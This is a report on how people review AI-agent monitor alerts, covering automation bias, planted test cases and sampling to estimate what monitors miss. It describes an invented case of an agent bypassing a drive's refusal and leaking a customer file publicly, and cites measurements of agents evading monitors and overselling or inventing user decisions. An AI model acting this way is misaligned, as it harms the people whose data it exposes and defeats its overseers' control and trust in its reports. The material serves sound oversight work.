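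Each step in the plan can cite only the items that went directly into it. Suppose one step reads 200 transcripts and writes a note on each. The next step receives only the notes and concludes that 14 agents used public file-sharing sites after the internal drive failed. It can cite the 14 notes, but not the uploads. If one note is wrong, its citation looks as good as the other 13, and the analyst will discover the mistake only by tracing the note back to its transcript. Passing the original tool calls along with the notes would solve this, but would give the model more to read.

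Software can check that a quotation matches the transcript word for word, but someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. In HANSEL, about 16% of the passages that a model picked out as evidence were invalid, partly because it sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page. The model also missed about 14% of the pages that people had labelled as evidence.

Omissions are harder to cite because no single passage proves, for example, that an agent never told the user a link was public. The screen would have to list every message the agent sent to the user, but that list is usually short enough to read in full.

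### Before or after the first judgment

The interface could show the monitor's score and reasons as soon as the reviewer opens a case, or only after she reaches a first verdict. The main worry about showing them early is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design and results. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The comparison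 isn't with unaided reading, so part of each gap probably reflects help from the correct suggestions.

A false alert is like an AI's mark on a healthy scan. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how such marks affect people reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false marks. New reviewers may therefore be more likely to confirm false alerts if they see the monitor's reasons first.

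False reassurance from an AI can make people miss problems they would otherwise catch. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing there, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. A low score beside an unflagged session could have the same effect, so people who check such sessions should look at the session before they see its score.

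Reviewers may trust an agent monitor less than those radiologists trusted their AI. At the high threshold in the example month, 62.5% of alerts are false, compared with 30% of the AI's suggestions for the last 40 mammograms. But a bad explanation can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct alert, as the false explanations in Kezendirane's tests could have done.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of product reviews and some of the reviews themselves, varying which came first. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them. Participants were choosing a dog leash for a friend, which is very different from investigating a data leak, but the result favours reading the transcript before the monitor's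 explanation.

A recorded first verdict also shows whether the monitor is helping. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first decision to match wrong advice, which nobody can measure without knowing the first decision. Cases where the person already agreed with the AI don't count, because she may have reached the same decision on her own.

The best argument for showing the monitor's output early is that reviewers don't have time to read the whole transcript first, so they need to know where to look. People also become attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which people had initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.58, apparently for each point on a five-point scale), even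 after allowing for who was right. A reviewer who has already judged a session harmless may therefore stick to that verdict despite a good explanation from the monitor.

Showing a monitor's score can also help people decide how far to trust the monitor. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence level followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. But a monitor's score usually isn't a probability, so the screen should show what share of past alerts with similar scores turned out to involve harmful activity.

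Hiding the score completely is difficult. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed the AI's verdict before anyone opened a scan. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in one program, then switched to another for the rest. Someone reviewing an alert queue already knows that the monitor flagged each session, and can guess at its score from its position in the queue.

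A sensible compromise is to show the location of the flagged step at once but withhold the reasons and exact score until the reviewer has answered a few questions. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were likewise told to leave the AI's marks off at first. If the extra questions add two minutes to a 20-minute review, the number of sessions reviewed each month falls from 500 to about 455. That is acceptable in the example month, because reviewers may find almost nothing in the lowest-ranked sessions. For urgent alerts, the interface should show everything immediately.

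None of these experiments used agent transcripts, so an organisation should run its own test of the order. It could randomly assign each order to half of its cases and compare how many known harmful sessions reviewers recognise under each.

### A case screen for the leaked customer file

The screen needs specific questions for the first verdict. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from their errors, is a useful model. Its human judges had to assess each action by the information the agent had at the time, count only the user's own words as consent, and answer "unsure" if the record didn't settle a question. Two of its authors gave identical answers to all 60 questions about ten cases. This was a small test by people who knew the rules well, but precise questions probably leave less room for disagreement than asking how risky an action was.

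The invented screen below applies this evidence to the session with the monthly report. The studies support each of its elements separately, but none tested them together.

| Element | What the reviewer sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Repair the monthly report and put it on the team's internal drive." Link to the user's message | Only the user's words count as consent in *SecondChance* |
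| Flagged step | 77: uploaded `customers_october.csv` (8,312 rows) to a public file-sharing site | Exact tool calls went with fewer unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues |
| Steps around it | 74: created the file. 75: internal drive refused it. 76: searched for sites that need no account. 78: put the link in the ticket | One sentence did not help with chains of several steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that most steps are not evidence |
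| Current state | Link opens without a login. Two downloads. Checked at 14:20 | Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people never ran a check that could expose the defect |
| Not known | Who downloaded the file. Whether the user allowed public sharing outside this session | Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see what the agent had not found |
| First verdict | Did customer data leave the company? Did the user permit it? Yes, no or unsure | An early AI summary had more influence in the experiment by Wang and colleagues |
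| Monitor's view, shown after the first verdict | Reasons with links to steps 75 to 78. "30 of the last 80 alerts in this score range were harmful" | A measured rate helps the reviewer decide how far to trust the alert |
| Actions | Disable the link, pause the agent, escalate, open the full transcript | Highlighted evidence can be incomplete, and some harm is still spreading |

The screen has no green ticks for completed requirements. The tests passed and the agent closed the ticket, but neither fact bears on whether the agent leaked the file. The reviewer can find both in the transcript.

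The reviewer can use the buttons as soon as the case opens. Here she should disable the link before answering any questions, because someone else could download the customer data while she reads. She can then compare the instruction with step 75, see that the agent bypassed a refusal, and answer "yes" to the first question and "unsure" to the second. She could message the user to find out whether anyone had approved the public upload.

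## Why reviewers miss rare cases, and how planted tests help

A reviewer can have all the evidence on her screen and still mark a harmful session as harmless. Psychologists have studied two causes. The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention during a long watch. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, even when people are rested and have unlimited time. A break can restore attention but doesn't change how rare harmful sessions are, so the two problems need different remedies.

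### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. To investigate, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. Their attention declined after half an hour, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

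Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly.

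A double step lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. A scan or a transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on, a difference noted in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. So Mackworth's half hour is not a limit for people who review agents. But a reviewer can scroll past a public upload while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were either rare (10% of displays) or common (50%). As the title states, people missed rare targets mainly when their minds were wandering, so the two causes probably overlap.

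### Missing targets because they are rare

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like X-rays of baggage. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the participants missed 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 30% at a prevalence of 1%.

The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed at about 1% of scans, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew this session was an experiment, so prevalence was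 not the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real.

Wolfe's team also found the effect in trained airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Data from Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, suggest that performance can fall much further. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Detection depended on how rare each item was, not just on how rare illegal items were overall. A reviewer who sees a data leak every day might therefore still miss an agent that deletes backups.

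*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the experiment closest to agent review, because it involved messages rather than pictures. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, though each participant at that rate received only three.

Researchers don't always find that people miss rare cases more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices didn't miss abnormalities more often when they were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

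### Reluctance or loss of skill

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss more harmful sessions. The theory assumes that each session gives her an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful sessions tend to look worse than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how bad a session must look before she calls it harmful. Researchers estimate both from her hit rate (the share of harmful sessions she calls harmful) and her false alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions she calls harmful):

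d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to say "harmful". The table shows an invented reviewer in three conditions.

| Condition | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
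| More reluctant to say "harmful" | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell the difference | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Reluctance and loss of skill both lower her hit rate to 69%, and only the false alarms show which one is responsible.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' g of 1.8), but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Small studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true increase could be smaller.

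An experiment described by Becker and colleagues also points to reluctance to call an item a target. When people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned in another experiment, where people also had to decide whether the item they picked really was a target. Asking a reviewer to mark the most suspicious step might therefore help her find it but not help her judge it.

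The mammography results suggest some loss of sensitivity as well. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, they would have caught about 83% of the cancers in the clinic instead of 70%. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 scans of each kind and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

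Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from reluctance or lost sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity declined in most of them. Critics replied that people in modern vigilance tests raise hardly any false alarms. If somebody becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm, her hits fall but her false alarms can't fall much further, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think dismissing every measured loss would be a mistake. A team whose reviewers rarely call harmless sessions harmful would have the same difficulty interpreting its figures.

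### Are some misses only slips?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often notice a rare target just after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. In their 2007 experiment, 20 people searched for tools among other objects, taking less than three seconds on average. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
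|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the group with the key had missed 27% of the rarest targets, so they corrected nearly two thirds of those misses. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so there may still have been an effect.

Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that neither a correction option nor a compulsory confirmation removed the effect in later experiments with harder searches. Slips therefore seem to explain many misses in quick, easy searches, but not in difficult ones. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips caused radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Slips are even less likely in a 20-minute review. But reviewers who close a run of obvious false alerts within seconds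 could easily close a real one by mistake, so the interface should let them reopen the last few.

### How often reviewers meet a real case

The prevalence of real cases in a review queue is the same as the precision of its alerts, so the alert threshold determines how rare harm appears to reviewers. In the example month, precision at the low threshold is 0.9%, so a reviewer who picks alerts at random meets a real case about once in 112 reviews, or once every four or five working days at 25 reviews a day. At the high threshold, precision is 37.5%, and she meets one in about every three reviews, or nine a day.

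These figures are close to the 1% and 50% in the 2005 experiment, but that experiment's miss rates may not apply to reading transcripts. There is also less evidence for queues with a prevalence below 1%, because most of the rare-target conditions Caruso and colleagues analysed were at 2% to 5%.

Reviewers are partly right to demand more evidence when harm is rare. The odds that an alert is real are about 67 times lower in the low threshold's queue, so equally suspicious evidence points to a much smaller chance of harm, but a missed case does just as much damage. Under the earlier cutoff, the reviewer should send a second reader any session with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. A written rule like this might counteract her reluctance better than a reminder to stay alert.

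Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox": when automation makes attacks rarer, people become more likely to miss those that remain. Removing false alerts has the opposite effect, because it makes real cases a larger share of the queue. The paradox applies to software that blocks harmful actions. If it stopped 45 of the 60 harmful sessions flagged at the high threshold and kept them out of the queue, precision would fall from 37.5% to 13%. Blocking them is still worthwhile, but the organisation could leave some blocked attempts in the queue so that reviewers keep seeing real examples.

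### Planted weapons at airports

A planted test case is a known harmful example that software puts among the real cases. Many airports use one such system, threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately shows that it was a test.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes of planting threat images in baggage X-rays. The planted images make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback they would rarely get from real threats, and show what share of planted threats each screener catches. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

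An organisation could make planted agent sessions from confirmed cases by changing the names, dates and files. To plant scans, Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and numbers, attach suitable histories and keep the scans out of official records. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one earlier. In a planted agent session, the buttons on the case screen would have to appear to work without disabling a real link or pausing a real agent. The interface should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer gives her verdict, before she contacts a customer.

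### Do planted cases improve detection?

Becker and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each of the two targets appeared in 10% of the real displays. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 real displays raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear change in false alarms. Another experiment showed that planted targets could help even without feedback, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it people never learn that they missed a planted target.

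Chen and Howe had less success when they compared double reading with a system in which one person read each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets. The planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. When the targets were letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds with double reading. They seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that sensitivity had improved. Planted cases are therefore a poor replacement for second readers, but they may be useful where missing harm is much worse than checking a false alarm.

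Feedback on every case could make reviewers miss more rare cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted cases, or telling reviewers about real cases they missed, reminds them that targets do appear.

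### What 25 planted cases cost and measure

Suppose 25 of the 500 monthly reviews are of planted cases, and these 25 take about eight hours. If reviewers pick the other alerts at random from the low threshold's queue, one in 17 reviews would involve a harmful case, instead of one in 112. But reviewers would also examine 25 fewer real alerts. If they previously recognised 68% of the harmful sessions they opened, they would have to recognise about 72% to find as many as before. An improvement like the one in the experiment with 32 students would be enough to reach that rate.

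Planted cases cause reviewers to miss far fewer harmful sessions if reviewers work down a ranked list, because they give up only the 25 lowest-ranked reviews. If the last 340 reviews contain one harmful session, giving up those 25 means missing about 0.07 harmful sessions on average. The software should put many of the planted cases in this lower part of the list, where reviewers otherwise see almost no harm.

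Twenty-five cases give only a rough measurement. If reviewers catch 70% of planted cases in the long run, the standard error for n cases is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

For 25 planted cases, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The 95% range is about 18 points either way, so the result could vary between 52% and 88% from month to month without any change in skill. After a year and 300 planted cases, the 95% range narrows to about 5 points either way.

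Judging individuals takes even longer. If five people share the queue, each sees about five planted cases a month. A reviewer who catches 70% in the long run will catch two or fewer of her five in about one month in six, so it would be unfair to send her for retraining because of one bad month.

Planted harmful cases also measure only how often reviewers catch harmful cases. To tell whether reviewers have become reluctant to flag sessions or have lost skill, the organisation needs their false alarm rate as well. It could measure this by planting harmless cases too, as Evans and colleagues did, or by having a second reader check sessions that reviewers called harmful.

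### Planted cases that look artificial

If reviewers can recognise a test, their score will overstate how well they find real harm. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a threat might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

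Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere. The figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that screeners will reliably detect real weapons.

Reviewers could tell that an agent session was planted if somebody inserted a harmful upload and the agent's later steps ignored it. Adapting a complete, confirmed case avoids this problem. The organisation can also mix planted cases with old real ones and ask reviewers who have seen neither to guess which are planted. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases need more work.

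### Learning to look for the wrong thing

Planted cases may train reviewers to find only the kinds of harm those cases contain. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os when every planted target was a T, and the reverse when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because people tended to look first at letters that resembled the more common planted target. However, people did not get significantly worse at finding the target that was never planted, so the main danger is a false sense of security about harms the planted cases don't include.

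The planted cases need not be exact copies of real ones. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team, people searching for guns and knives still benefited from practice with different ones. Planted customer-data leaks might therefore help reviewers spot leaks of other files, but probably not deleted backups. An organisation should plant many kinds of harm, especially serious ones that reviewers rarely see. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could show every kind of threat often enough for this to work, and agents can cause harm in more ways than passengers can pack weapons. An organisation also can't plant kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

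### Breaks, rotation and bursts of practice

The evidence that breaks help comes mainly from long watches like Mackworth's, but breaks don't remove the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff prompted people to take a break after every 200 displays, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is less direct. Mackworth's telephone call suggests that an interruption can restore attention, and switching tasks provides an interruption while still getting useful work done. A reviewer could spend an hour on alerts and then prepare planted cases or update the monitor's instructions. A trial could show whether reviewers who rotate catch more planted cases than those who stay on the queue all day.

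*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of practice with common targets helped. In the method Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 displays, 2% of which contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 displays interrupted this search, and in these blocks half the displays contained a target and people received feedback. The miss rate for rare targets fell to the rate for common ones, but false alarms rose. Bursts also improved sensitivity in later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer.

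The benefit wears off within a few dozen trials. That many trials can take minutes in a laboratory, but a few dozen agent reviews take more than a day. It is unclear whether the loss depends more on the number of cases reviewed or on elapsed time. Forty full practice sessions would take a reviewer over 13 hours, so an organisation would have to use short excerpts. At two minutes each, 40 excerpts would take 80 minutes.

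Becker and colleagues compared one burst of 50 practice displays with 50 planted targets scattered among the real displays, and both improved detection by a similar amount. Scattered planted cases are the better default for a review queue because they also measure performance throughout the month. A short burst could help before a reviewer starts on the lowest-ranked alerts or when she returns from a long absence.

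## Sampling sessions that raised no alert

At the high threshold in the example month, 40 of the 999,840 sessions that raised no alert are harmful, and reviewers who open only alerts will never see them. They can calculate precision from their own verdicts, but not recall, because recall depends on how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. If the monitor had missed 4,000 instead of 40, their queue would look the same. Planted cases don't help them estimate recall, because those cases test the reviewers and not the monitor.

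A single monitor can miss many problems. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied several automated checks to 107 sessions. At least one check flagged 55 of them, but the check on how the agent carried out its task flagged only six, so an organisation that relied on that check alone would have missed 89% of the sessions with problems. Many of those problems may have been poor service rather than harm, so the percentage is not evidence of how much a safety monitor misses.

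People might read unflagged sessions to find harmful ones, to estimate how many remain, or to deter misconduct. To find harmful sessions, they should look where harm is most likely. To estimate how many remain, they should give every session a known chance of selection, even those that look harmless. To deter misconduct, they should choose sessions in a way nobody can predict. Reading the 500 sessions just below the alert threshold might turn up a case or two, but the organisation would still know nothing about the other 999,340.

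### What 500 random reviews can establish

If a share p of the unflagged sessions is harmful, each random draw misses with probability 1 − p. The chance that n draws include at least one harmful session is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 40 harmful sessions among 999,840, p is about 0.004%. Reviewers who spent all 500 of a month's reviews on random sessions would find 0.02 harmful sessions on average, and would have a 2% chance of finding any. For a 95% chance, they would need to review about 75,000 sessions, which would take twelve and a half years at that rate.

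If reviewers find no harmful sessions in a sample of n, the 3 ÷ n limit used earlier for false positive rates also applies to the harmful share, p, because n clean draws in a row have only a 5% chance of occurring when p is about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients. After 500 clean reviews, the limit is 0.6%, so up to about 6,000 of the sessions that raised no alert could be harmful, and the monitor's recall could be anything above 1%.

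Reviewers also miss some of the harm in the sessions they read, which weakens the limit further. If they recognise a share s of harmful sessions, p × s replaces p in the formula. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of calculation to plan an audit of tests for AI agents. The aim was to rule out flaws in 5% or more of a test's transcripts. This takes about 75 clean transcripts if people recognise 80% of flaws, or about 120 with an automated scanner that recognises only half.

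The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be conservative can backfire when people base decisions on them, and they recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known. A manager who planned for 6,000 missed sessions might hire dozens of reviewers when there are only 40 to find. If she had expected 40 before the sample but was very unsure, 500 clean reviews should lower her expectation only to about 39, assuming an exponential distribution for the harmful share.

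### How lawyers estimate what a search missed

Lawyers who search large collections of documents for evidence have a similar problem. In technology-assisted review, software ranks documents by likely relevance, people read those near the top, and the rest form a discard pile. For an elusion test, people read a random sample of that pile. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, or the "error rate of the discard pile" in Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to the company's document review software. It leads directly to recall:

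recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × size of the discard pile)

ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through a case in which a search found about 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. A sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones, so the true elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is probably between 0.06% and 0.81%. That would mean the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents and had a recall between 83% and 99%, which is good enough for a court.

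The same sample size would be much less informative for agent sessions. If a sample of 1,078 unflagged sessions from the example month were all harmless, which is by far the most likely result, up to 2,800 harmful ones could remain and recall could be as low as 2%. The legal test works because about 3% of the documents in the collection were relevant, compared with 0.01% of the agent sessions.

Elusion tests also miss harmful sessions whose alerts a reader wrongly closed. ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and advises also sampling the documents people have already read. In the earlier example, the first reader wrongly closed the alerts on six harmful sessions. That brings the number missed to 46, but only 40 of them are among the unflagged sessions an elusion test samples. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends sampling all documents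 together, but that wouldn't help much here, because only 160 sessions in a million raised an alert and a sample would include few of them. Closed alerts need their own sample, and the second readings recommended earlier can provide it.

### Drawing more often where harm is likelier

Stratified sampling divides sessions into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose 5,000 sessions scored just below the threshold and 20 of the 40 missed sessions are among them. If reviewers draw their 500 sessions from this group, they should find two harmful ones on average, a hundred times as many as if they drew from all unflagged sessions. They have about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

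An organisation can also choose the groups by criteria other than scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that came close to a limit on length, runs with tool errors, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. Financial auditors often use the amount of money at stake. In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. An organisation could similarly give sessions with access to live customer data 20 times the usual chance. If 10,000 of the sessions had such access, they would make up about 17 of every 100 draws instead of one.

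Unequal chances distort a simple count, so each find needs a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. Adding up the weights gives an unbiased estimate of the total:

estimated harmful sessions = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the harmful sessions found

Suppose reviewers draw 400 of the 5,000 near-threshold sessions and 100 of the other 994,840 each month. A near-threshold session has an 8% chance of selection, so each harmful one they find counts as 12.5 in the estimate. A session from the large group has about a 0.01% chance, so each harmful one counts as almost 10,000. If the large group contained 20 harmful sessions each month, its estimate would be zero in about 499 months out of 500 and almost 10,000 in the other. These estimates would average about 20 over many months, but no single month's estimate would be useful.

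Weighting matters just as much when measuring a monitor's recall. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 500 transcripts. Reviewers read 25 flagged transcripts and find 20 violations, then read 25 unflagged ones and find one. A simple count gives a recall of 20 out of 21, or 95%. But each flagged transcript they read represents two in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 18, so the weighted recall is 40 out of 58, or 69%.

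Mohl and colleagues sampled in this way, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They had wanted about 100 confirmed violations of each kind, which would have meant reading around 1,000 random transcripts if violations occurred in 10% of them. Even with stratified samples, they struggled to find enough violations. They estimated that one scanner caught 74% of tool failures, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. Their reviewers could also see the scanner's output while grading, which may have biased them towards its verdicts.

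### Why some draws must stay random

A session with no chance of selection can't be given a weight, because computing one would mean dividing by zero. If reviewers never sample the lowest-scoring sessions, no calculation can estimate what those sessions contain, and a new kind of harm that the monitor scores at 0.01 will go undetected.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly drawn tax returns a year, sampling different groups of taxpayers at different rates, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to find new kinds of non-compliance. It also uses these audits to train one of its main risk scores. Separate audits target risky returns to recover money.

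*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one programme could do both jobs. It used IRS records from 2006 to 2014 to simulate 600 audits a year from a pool of more than 10,000 returns. The bias column shows the average difference between the estimated and true average underpayment over 20 simulations, and the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

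| How the returns were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% drawn at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random draws weighted towards risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Auditing only the riskiest returns recovered slightly more money, though the first three amounts were too close to tell apart statistically, and it gave the most biased estimate. Replacing a tenth of the audits with random ones removed more than half of the bias. Weighted draws removed nearly all of it, but individual estimates varied widely. The balance would be less favourable for agents, because random auditing benefited here from how common errors were. About half of the randomly chosen returns needed a correction of at least $200, so even a small random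 sample contained plenty of cases.

### Letting software read most of the sample

A second monitor can screen the 75,000 sessions that reviewers can't read themselves. If it flags half of the harmful sessions that the first monitor missed and 0.1% of harmless ones, it would need to screen a random sample of about 150,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful session. Reviewers would then check only the flagged sessions. About 150 of these would be false alarms, which would take about 50 hours to check.

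Running a second monitor on sessions that raised no alert is the most practical way to search for very rare harm, but the results are hard to interpret. If the second monitor finds nothing, the upper limit on the harmful share depends on its recall for harmful sessions that the first monitor missed. That recall is unknown and probably lower than its overall recall, because a second language model may well miss the same sessions as the first. The second monitor should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, for example in its underlying model, its instructions and the records it can access.

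### A measurement on 8,600 coding sessions

Estimates are much more useful when the behaviour is common. The August 2026 study by Zhang and the team behind Docent at Transluce, mentioned earlier for its severity ratings, measured two kinds of misbehaviour. It used a language model to judge all of the roughly 8,600 sessions, so the result doesn't depend on which ones had raised alerts.

The researchers chose the behaviours by reading individual sessions and noticing patterns. The two behaviours were overselling, described earlier, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging unreviewed code.

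| | Public sessions: any case | Public sessions: severe | Transluce's sessions: any case | Transluce's sessions: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe rate of nearly 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, it is about 1.1%. In one severe case, a tool meant to collect the user's answers returned nothing 16 times, and the agent recorded a dozen product decisions that the user had never made.

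Zhang describes how the team built the judge. Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, expanded a short description of each behaviour into detailed instructions with worked examples. The researchers edited these instructions, ran them on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases that the judge rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. After several revisions, they had a second model argue against each severe verdict, as described earlier. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

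Most of these checks were for false alarms among severe cases, and few were for severe cases that the judge had missed. The researchers acknowledge that lies by omission were hard to detect, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing. The true rates may therefore be higher.

An elusion test would work well here. The judge found about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in 4,990 public sessions. If people read 300 of the other 4,895 sessions and found no severe cases, the judge would have missed at most about 49, so its recall would be at least 66%. This estimate assumes that people recognise every case they read. The reading would take about 100 hours at 20 minutes a session.

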